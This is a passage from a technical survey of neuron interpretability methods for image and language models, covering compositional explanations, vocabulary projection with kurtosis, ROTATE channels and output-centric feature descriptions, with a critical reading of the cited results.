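Some of the rise in IoU is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can always keep a short one. It is also very easy to raise a low IoU by adding a concept with OR. In the example with 1,000 firing pixels, the first concept had an IoU of 1/21. Adding a second concept that doesn't overlap with the first raises the score if the neuron fires on more than 1 in 22 of the second concept's pixels. The neuron fires on 1 in 200 pixels overall, so a fairly weak association is enough. A long formula is therefore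 weak evidence that the neuron responds to each concept in it as a separate feature.

Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas for a random sample of 128 units:

| What the formula seems to describe | Units |
|---|---|
| Related concepts, such as different kinds of tower | 50 (39%) |
| Concepts with a shared look but no obvious shared meaning | 28 (22%) |
| One concept with another excluded, such as water that isn't blue | 10 (8%) |
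| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 (31%) |

An example from the second row is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as a detector of vertical rails, something Broden doesn't label. They call the units in the last row polysemantic, and the sample gives a 95% interval of 24% to 40% for the share of units in that row.

The number of neurons that a single concept describes depends on the standard used. By Network Dissection's cutoff, 39% of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer detect some concept. In ResNet-18, the average unit's best single concept passes the cutoff, but none of the four groups in the table consists of units that one label fully describes. A neuron that responds to towers or vertical rails may be responding to one feature, even if describing it takes several labels. If such neurons count as monosemantic, up to 69% of the sampled units could be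 monosemantic.

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced pixels with sentence pairs, and image labels with properties such as the presence of a given word. Several neurons depended on crude cues. One fired when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second did not, and contributed to the verdict "contradiction". When units with a high IoU were active, accuracy tended to be higher in the image model (a correlation of 0.31) but lower in the language model (−0.60), so a neuron that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily help the model perform well.

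"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" also uses its logical formulas to change predictions, by pasting in image patches or inserting words chosen to activate particular neurons. This tests whether neurons affect the output, which overlap with a concept doesn't measure. But a pasted patch affects many neurons at once, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the intended neuron caused it.

### Weaker activations and new vocabularies

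Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold for images. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the method to weaker activations by dividing a neuron's activations into ranges and finding a formula for each one. A neuron can then have one description for its strongest responses and another for its moderate ones.

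La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also removed the need for people to outline concepts. The user supplies a list of concepts in words, and a segmentation model assigns each pixel to the concept it most likely shows. They tested this on 512 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on places, with five activation ranges per neuron and up to three concepts per formula. For the lowest and highest ranges, the averages were:

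| Activation range | Outlines from | IoU | Share of firing inside the described region | Share of the described region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | People | 0.219 | 35% | 37% |
| Lowest | Segmentation model | 0.212 | 33% | 38% |
| Highest | People | 0.070 | 18% | 14% |
| Highest | Segmentation model | 0.079 | 21% | 14% |

The segmentation model's outlines worked about as well as human ones, so a lack of labelled images no longer has to limit the method. The formulas still describe the neurons only loosely. In the highest range, about 80% of the firing was outside the region the formula described.

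The lowest range likely covers much more of each image, and large areas overlap more by chance. If a neuron's range and a formula each cover 30% of the pixels at random, their IoU is about 0.18. The higher scores in the lowest range therefore probably don't mean that weak activations are easier to explain. These averages also combine neurons that one concept might describe well with neurons that need several, so they don't show how common each kind is.

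Even with an open vocabulary, the segmentation model can only label concepts that the user lists. It gives every pixel one of these labels, so if the list omits vertical rails, it labels their pixels as something else. The user can inspect the results, add a concept and rerun the analysis, but first has to suspect that a concept is missing.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can also miss the formula with the highest IoU, and offers a search that is guaranteed to find it. For example, suppose a neuron fires only on red cars. "Red" and "car" could each score poorly alone, because most red things aren't cars and most cars aren't red. If neither is among the ten concepts that beam search keeps after its first step, it may never try "red AND car". The neuron's description could then be a long list of loosely related objects, which would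 make it look more polysemantic than it is.

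## Projecting language-model neurons onto the vocabulary

Output-space projection shows which words a language-model neuron makes more or less likely when it fires, whereas top-activating examples and activation maps show what makes a neuron fire.

### From output weights to a list of tokens

The hidden state, or residual stream, is a running total to which each layer adds its output. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w$ adds $a\,w$ to this total, so a negative activation pushes it in the opposite direction from a positive one.

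*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model turns the final total into a prediction. The model first normalises the total by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes the dot product of the normalised total with each vocabulary token's output vector, which gives each token a number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4, but adding 2 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

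A neuron's own share of the logits is easy to estimate because dot products add up. If $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, the neuron's score for that token is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot w$$

A neuron with an activation of 3 adds about $3z_t$ to the logit of token $t$, if we ignore the normalisation and any later layers. Sorting the vocabulary by $z_t$ puts the tokens that the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-2 neuron whose promoted tokens include whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, so the neuron apparently helps to predict years.

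### Turning the list into one score

A neuron that promotes a few tokens strongly has a different distribution of scores from one that affects the whole vocabulary a little. Excess kurtosis measures this difference. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's scores, it is

$$\frac{1}{V} \sum_{t=1}^{V} \left( \frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right)^4 - 3$$

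The fourth power makes extreme scores count heavily. A token one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, and a token ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. The average fourth power for a normal distribution is 3, so subtracting 3 gives that distribution a value of zero.

Kurtosis should track selectivity. If a neuron's output weights mix many unrelated directions, each token's score is the sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. A neuron that writes in the direction of a single concept should instead have a few very large scores, on tokens related to that concept.

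Suppose that a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens with standard normal scores, except for 100 tokens that score 10. The variance is 1.198, and the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 22.84, of which the 100 tokens supply nearly 20. The excess kurtosis is $22.84 / 1.198^2 - 3$, or about 13. Changing the exceptional tokens gives these results:

| Exceptional tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
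| 100 at 10, all about one concept | 12.9 |
| 50 at 10 about one concept, 50 at 10 about an unrelated one | 12.9 |
| 50 at 10 and 50 at −10 | 13.0 |
| 200 at 7.07 | 6.0 |
| 10 at 10 | 1.8 |
| 1 at 30 | 15.5 |

The formula uses only the scores, so the result is the same whether the 100 tokens are all fruits or half fruits and half legal terms. A neuron that promotes two unrelated concepts can therefore score as high as one that promotes a single concept.

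Mixing concepts can still lower kurtosis. If the output weight vector has a fixed length, a neuron that splits it equally between two unrelated concepts of 100 tokens each gives those tokens scores of about 7.07, instead of the 10 it would give the tokens of a single concept. Its kurtosis falls from 12.9 to 6.0. But a neuron that promotes 200 tokens of one broad concept at 7.07 also has a kurtosis of 6.0, so the number of concepts can't be inferred from kurtosis alone.

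Kurtosis also does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Doubling them doubles every $z_t$ and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. A neuron with a negligible effect on the prediction can therefore score as high as one with a large effect.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis while studying whether neurons that recur across models are easier to interpret. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest activation correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four results. They then subtracted the neuron's average correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. This standard is stricter than the one for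 Rosetta neurons, which has no minimum correlation.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT-2 Medium model qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher, at 4.2%, in GPT-2 Small.

Universal neurons had larger weights than other neurons in the same layer and fired less often. Their total input before the nonlinear function was usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single uncommon feature. For other neurons, this input was close to normally distributed. Universal neurons also tended to have high vocabulary kurtosis, which is a separate finding because it concerns the distribution of scores over tokens rather than activations over texts.

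In the later layers, almost all universal neurons had one of three patterns of token scores. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and have little effect on most others, like the neuron for years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Both types have high kurtosis, but skewness distinguishes them. It uses the third power instead of the fourth, which keeps the sign, so it is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

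Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two groups, such as tokens that do and don't begin with a space, and promote one group while suppressing the other. Gurnee and colleagues identified them by the high variance of their scores. Kurtosis can miss them. If half the tokens have scores centred on 2 and the other half on −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the excess kurtosis is −1.3, even though the neuron clearly separates the two groups.

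Prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token was one they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons temper plausible but uncertain predictions. A neuron that suppresses years is therefore still related to years, and a researcher who reads only the top of its token list would miss this.

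### Neurons that promote no particular token

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had some of the largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its token scores. It has no later layers to influence, so its output seemed to have almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that it works through the final normalisation. Its output lengthens the hidden state in a direction that barely affects any logit, so the normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

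Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is less confident. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that have this kind of effect entropy neurons, since entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread.

Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, where about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions hardly affect the logits and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed made little difference to the effect on the model's predictions for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most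 of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA-2-7B.

Vocabulary kurtosis isn't suited to detecting neurons whose effects on all tokens are close to zero. It divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences between such a neuron's token scores. The neuron's token list also ranks these near-zero effects.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from a guess based on token frequency alone. The kurtosis of such a neuron reflects how token frequencies are distributed, so a high value wouldn't mean that the neuron promotes a concept.

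Other neurons act on attention. An attention head, the part of an attention layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, often puts all its attention on the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head adds for this token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens, so attending to the first token practically switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues identified neurons that control how much attention heads pay to the first token. When they removed one layer 4 neuron's contribution from the input to a layer 5 head, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew. The neuron's influence depends on how the head processes the neuron's output, which the token scores don't measure.

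Any neuron before the last layer can affect the output through later layers in this way, and neurons in early layers have the most layers after them. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that fire almost only when the current token is one particular word. These neurons are highly selective, but they may give later layers more information about the word without directly promoting any token. Low kurtosis in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

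### Do known concept neurons score higher?

Testing whether kurtosis tracks monosemanticity requires neurons already known to encode a single concept. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used a published set of "concept vectors", the output weights of individual MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They compared the kurtosis of these neurons with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

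The test isn't fully independent, however. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues found the concept vectors in this set by inspecting vocabulary projections. Neurons with a clear list of related tokens were therefore more likely to enter the set, and they are also likely to have high kurtosis. Hong and colleagues also found that ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge from the model, which is separate causal evidence that the neurons encode their concepts. But the search would have missed monosemantic neurons that lack a clear token list, so these results don't cover them.

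High kurtosis also doesn't reliably identify concept neurons. If 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000 resembled the concept neurons in Llama-2-7B, half of them would be above the 90th percentile for kurtosis, along with 950 other neurons. Only 5% of the neurons above that cutoff would then be among the 100. Some of the other 950 may be monosemantic too, but the test can't show how many.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2-7B. The median was near zero at the start, rose sharply early in training and became highest in the middle and final layers. High kurtosis is therefore learned and doesn't come from the architecture, but a neuron could equally have high kurtosis because it learned to promote two unrelated groups of tokens.

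### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

If a polysemantic neuron's weights are a mixture of directions, some of those directions might have high kurtosis even when the neuron doesn't. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to find them. It starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length with high vocabulary kurtosis, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \text{kurtosis}(v)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

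where $\text{kurtosis}(v)$ is the excess kurtosis of the token scores that $v$ produces. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises vectors that point away from $w$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To produce $v$, ROTATE reflects $w$ in a mirror plane and adjusts the plane by gradient descent.

Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then ignores the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, for 50 rounds. Without this step, repeated searches kept finding much the same channel. Four runs from different random starts produced similar sets of channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

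Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both of which have gated MLPs. A neuron in a gated MLP has two sets of input weights, and its activation is

$$\sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. Broadly, the gate weights determine whether the neuron fires, and the other input weights determine the sign of its activation. ROTATE can split either set of input weights, as well as the output weights.

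Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its activation. It activates positively on technical text about negative and positive quantities, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The channels in its output weights reflect both uses. A positive activation promotes "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets used in code. A negative activation reverses the scores and promotes "wasn't", "wait", "until" and the Spanish and French equivalents of "until".

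### Testing the channels

For 20 neurons in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked when the neuron's unsplit gate weights were projected onto the vocabulary. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, and 97.1% were outside the top 200. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE reveals tokens that a direct projection misses. But the search could have introduced those tokens by moving away from the original weights, so the channels need to be tested against the neuron's behaviour to show that they represent something it does.

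One test, called faithfulness, measures whether a channel's description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model described each gate channel from its top tokens and activating texts, then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly on average than the others.

The other test, completeness, measures how many of a neuron's activations the channels explain. The researchers sampled 100 of a neuron's 1,000 most activating texts and matched each to the channel whose direction was closest to that of the hidden state. A judge, also a language model, had to pick that channel's description from a list of five, in which the other four came from other neurons. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

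For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues used the latents of existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose directions best matched the neuron's gate weights, with two ways of describing them. The table gives the better SAE result in each case:

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
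| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every layer, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison may favour ROTATE because it had up to 50 channels per neuron against 15 SAE latents, and having more descriptions makes it easier to find one that suits a given text. The SAEs were also trained to reconstruct hidden states, not to split neurons.

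Guessing inflates the completeness scores. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right description, scores of 0.49 to 0.60 mean that it recognised the description in 36% to 50% of cases. The claim in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that the channels cover most of a neuron's top activations is therefore too strong. The test also doesn't require the judge to distinguish between channels of the same neuron, since all the wrong options come from other neurons.

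The unsplit weights reveal little, as a simpler method shows. It takes the top 50 tokens from the gate weights as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, both below chance.

### Removing a channel

Ablation gives more direct evidence that the channels matter. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's gate weights, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts matched to that channel but hardly changed on texts matched to other channels.

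Part of this result follows from the matching, which paired each text with the channel that had the largest $v \cdot x$. If $v$ has length 1, removing it lowers the gate's input by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, so removing the matched channel was likely to have an above-average effect. The near-complete loss of activation is still informative, because the matching alone doesn't guarantee it.

For the output weights, they inserted a neuron's weight vector into a prompt in place of a word's vector and had the model repeat the "word". The model's answers show which tokens it associates with the vector. Removing a channel made that channel's top tokens appear 87% to 90% less often in the answers on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made them appear 14% to 24% more often on average. The standard deviations for this second result were 55 to 60 percentage points, so the channels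 of some neurons may be far less separate than the averages suggest.

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined channel descriptions into whole-neuron descriptions for 150 Llama neurons and compared these with descriptions based on top-activating texts. A language-model judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions 63% to 69% of the time on texts ranked between 100 and 500 by activation. Compared with a method that used both top-activating texts and the unsplit weights' token lists, ROTATE did about as well on the 100 texts that activated a neuron most and better on texts that activated it less. This fits the earlier evidence that descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations often don't fit its weaker ones.

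### Kurtosis and model size

Dravid and colleagues used vocabulary kurtosis to study how selectivity changes as models grow. They divided the neurons in each size of Pythia into Rosetta neurons, which matched a neuron in OPT (another family of language models), and the rest, then calculated each group's mean excess kurtosis. The mean rose with model size for the Rosetta neurons but fell slightly and stayed near zero for the rest. They found the same pattern in OPT and Qwen-2.5.

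Rosetta neurons also made up a smaller share of all neurons in larger models. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons.

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends by assuming that a network has a limited capacity to give features their own neurons. They rank features by importance, so that feature $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Let $s_r$ be the variance that feature $r$ contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else. If making a feature cleaner has diminishing benefits and the total of all the $s_r$ can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, the best allocation is

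$$s_r = \left( \frac{r_0}{r} \right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above $r_0$, and zero for the rest. With $\beta = 2$, a network with four times as many neurons has about twice the $r_0$. If $r_0$ rises from 100 to 200, $s_r$ rises from 99 to 399 for the 10th feature, and from 0 to 0.78 for the 150th. Larger networks therefore isolate more features and isolate the most important ones better, but most of the additional neurons continue to carry mixtures.

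The kurtosis results agree with this theory but test it only indirectly. The theory is about the features that make a neuron fire, which can differ from the tokens the neuron promotes, and kurtosis measures only the latter.

Average kurtosis can also be misleading because a few neurons can dominate it. If 1% of neurons have a kurtosis of 1,000 and the rest have zero, the mean is 10. The rise among Rosetta neurons could come from many neurons becoming somewhat more selective or from a few becoming extreme. The median, or the share of neurons above a cutoff, would help distinguish these explanations.

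Kurtosis varies with depth, so a change in which layers contain Rosetta neurons could also affect the mean. Dravid and colleagues found no consistent trend in the depth of Rosetta neurons across model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, many Rosetta neurons were in early layers, where kurtosis tends to be low, so depth is unlikely to explain that model's high mean.

The near-zero mean kurtosis of other neurons doesn't show that they are all polysemantic, because partition neurons, neurons that control attention, and selective neurons in early layers can also have low kurtosis. Dravid and colleagues therefore treat kurtosis as a proxy for trends across large groups of neurons.

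### Badly trained tokens and missing words

Glitch tokens occur so rarely in the training text that the model never learns suitable vectors for them. Their vectors can be extremely long, and a dot product grows with vector length, so a glitch token can have an extreme score for no meaningful reason. In the example with 50,000 tokens, one token scoring 30 produced a higher kurtosis than 100 related tokens scoring 10 each. ROTATE often converged on glitch tokens until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded the known ones from the start.

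Gurnee et al. and Dravid et al. reduced this problem by using the cosine between a neuron's weights and each token's vector, which removes the effect of vector length. This might not solve the problem completely, because if the vectors of many glitch tokens point in similar directions, a neuron could align with all of them at once and still have high kurtosis.

The vocabulary also has no token for many of the things a model might represent. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire according to a token's position in the text, and no word means "about 200 tokens from the start". A neuron that represents sarcasm need not promote the word "sarcasm". Names that take several tokens can also be a problem. "Golden Gate Bridge" might be split into three tokens, each useful in many other contexts. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE doesn't cover functions such as tracking position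 and regulating confidence.

Some concepts have more tokens than others. The tokens for one channel in Gemma include "ride", "Ride", "riding", "rides" and "ridden", all forms of one word. This variation can make a neuron for a specific concept look less selective than one for a broad topic. In the invented vocabulary, a neuron that promotes ten forms of a word with a score of 10 has a kurtosis of 1.8, compared with 12.9 for a neuron that promotes 100 tokens on a broad topic with the same score.

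Vocabulary size has a similar effect. If 100 tokens score 10 and the rest have standard normal scores, kurtosis is 12.9 in a vocabulary of 50,000 but only 3.4 in one of 256,000, the size of Gemma's. Comparing neurons within one layer of one model, as Avrahamy and colleagues did with the concept neurons, is safer than applying the same cutoff to different models.

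## Neurons whose inputs and outputs suggest different concepts

A neuron's top-activating examples and output-space projection often suggest different concepts, so the two proxies may not measure selectivity for the same feature. This happens either because the neuron mixes unrelated features or because it detects one thing to predict another.

### Does the promoted token come next?

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the inputs and outputs of neurons in a 16-layer language model. It treats each MLP neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value that favours certain next tokens. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes MLP layers this way.

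For each neuron, Geva and colleagues searched the training data for the sentence opening that activated it most strongly. They then checked whether the token that followed was the one the neuron's output weights promote most. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose quickly to as much as 3.5%, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time.

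A random draw is an easy baseline to beat, because some tokens are far more common than others. If every neuron promoted "the", roughly 5% would match through word frequency alone. Comparing each neuron's promoted token with the top text of another neuron in the same layer would be a better control. Frequency can't explain the clearest cases, though. The table gives four of them, with the share of each neuron's top 50 texts in which the promoted token came next:

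| Layer | Most promoted token | Came next in | Example of an activating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | "part" | 92% | "owing in large" |
| 16 | "line" | 84% | "one ship of the" |
| 15 | "each" | 68% | "when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 12 | "jail" | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in" |

The test is also strict, since it uses one text per neuron and accepts only one token. A neuron that promotes "prison" just ahead of "jail" would fail on the last example. Geva and colleagues therefore examined the 100 neurons whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the promoted token followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 texts.

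The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is hard to interpret because, as Geva and colleagues suggest, these layers may represent tokens differently from the final layer. If so, the model's output vectors are the wrong ones to compare them with, and the neurons could have a consistent effect that the projection doesn't show.

This test detects a neuron that has learned a continuation, so the activating text and the promoted token can match without being about the same thing. For example, "line" has little to do with ships except in the phrase "ship of the line".

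### Three descriptions and two tests

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of describing a unit, which could be a neuron or an SAE latent. In each case a language model writes the description, but it sees different evidence:

- With top examples, it reads texts that strongly activate the unit.
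- With vocabulary projection, it reads the 50 tokens that the unit promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
- With the third method, the researchers run 32 random passages through the model twice, the second time holding the unit's activation at a high value. The describing model reads the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

The third method includes whatever later layers do with the unit's output, which a projection leaves out.

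Each description is then tested in two ways. For the input test, another language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't. The description passes if the fitting sentences activate the unit more strongly on average. For the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two randomly chosen units. A judge reads the description and the three sets of texts and has to pick the set written while the described unit was amplified, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

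The study covered 9,600 SAE latents from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, but its only ordinary neurons were 2,560 from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For these neurons, descriptions from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74.0% for the amplification method. A more elaborate method based on activating texts reached 89.8%.

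These figures look high partly because descriptions of neurons can easily pass the test by chance. A neuron's activation almost always differs at least slightly between two sets of sentences, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. If a latent's description is wrong, the latent is usually zero on both sets, and a tie counts as a failure, so scores for neurons and latents are not comparable.

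The neurons' best score on the output test was 45.8%. If the judge guessed whenever a description didn't help, then descriptions helped it recognise the right texts for only about 19% of neurons. The researchers amplified each unit enough to change the model's predictions by about the same amount, so weak effects alone don't explain the low score. Many neurons may change the text in ways that a short description doesn't capture.

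For three of the sets of latents, the percentages that passed each test were:

| Evidence for the description | Llama MLP: input | Llama MLP: output | GPT-2 hidden state: input | GPT-2 hidden state: output | GPT-2 MLP: input | GPT-2 MLP: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
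| Change when amplified | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Top examples were clearly the best single source for the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also conclude that top examples are generally worse on the output test, but the evidence for this is less consistent. For latents in Gemma-2's hidden state, vocabulary projection scored 56.5% and top examples scored 49.2%, a difference well outside the margins of error. In the table, the three single methods are within five points of each other on the output test, and top examples did slightly better than the other two for GPT-2's hidden state.

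Combining the evidence helped on both tests. Pooling all three sources raised the input score for GPT-2's hidden-state latents from 44.4% to 60.4%. Longer descriptions may account for some of this gain, because they give the sentence writer more ideas and a single activating token is enough to raise a sentence's score. Joining the three finished descriptions often worked best on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the joined description's shorter wording was easier for the judge to match with a set of texts.

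Promoted tokens can also help find activating inputs that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents in Gemma-2 that had never fired on a reference dataset and built prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the latents in the hidden state but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start marker and one token. With about 1,600 prompts per latent, some would have worked by luck, but the gap between the two kinds of latent is still informative. The hidden state carries the current token's vector from the start, so a latent there can read and promote the same token. An MLP layer computes something new, so the tokens its latents promote are a weaker guide to what activates them.

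### Business rivalry and the word "war"

One unit in the paper fires mainly on sentences about financial and business competition, but promotes tokens about war. It could be polysemantic, with one feature for business and an unrelated one for war. It could also implement a single rule that predicts "war" in text about commercial or social rivalry, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues favour the second reading.

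The two readings lead to different predictions about accounts of battles. A unit with separate features for business and war should fire on them, while a unit that implements the rule should stay mostly silent. If the unit implements the rule, "war" should also often follow the words that activate it, which is what Geva and colleagues tested. Removing the unit should then make "war" less likely after "bidding", with less effect after "civil". A list of top examples can't distinguish the two readings, because accounts of battles might activate the unit more weakly than the examples listed.

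A neuron also has the same output weights whatever made it fire. If a neuron fires on business rivalry and on recipes, and promotes both "war" and "oven", it promotes both every time, and other neurons have to cancel the wrong one. Avrahamy and colleagues, who found channels in neurons' weights, similarly note that different inputs activate different input channels, but all the output channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. The exception is a neuron in a gated MLP, where a negative activation reverses the output.

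A mismatch between one kind of input and one kind of output is therefore not a sign of polysemanticity by itself. A better sign is that the neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input or promotes several unrelated groups of tokens.

To see how common mismatches are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from top examples and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma-2 latents:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
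|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The second row contains cases like business and war. The last row has the best candidates for polysemanticity, and with 100 latents the 95% interval for its share is about 8% to 21%. The researchers included only latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, so bad descriptions alone are unlikely to explain the mismatches. But this also excludes every latent that is hard to describe on either side, and one would expect more of those to be polysemantic. "No clear relation" is also a human judgment, and someone who had never heard the phrase "ship of the line" would see no relation between ships and lines.

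### Input scores and output scores

Steering means changing a model's text by amplifying a unit, which people usually choose by reading its top-activating texts. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked whether this is a good way to choose, and sorted latents by whether they mainly reflect the model's input or affect its output.

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and find the token in each where its activation peaks. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens then ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

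$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ minus its value without the amplification.

The rank hardly affects the output score. In Gemma-2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability, which can't exceed 0.1% anyway. The score is practically the increase in the probability of one promoted token, so a latent that makes a single word very likely can score as high as one that promotes a whole topic.

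Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and latents in the layers between tended to score low on both. Most latents scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, and only a few scored high on both.

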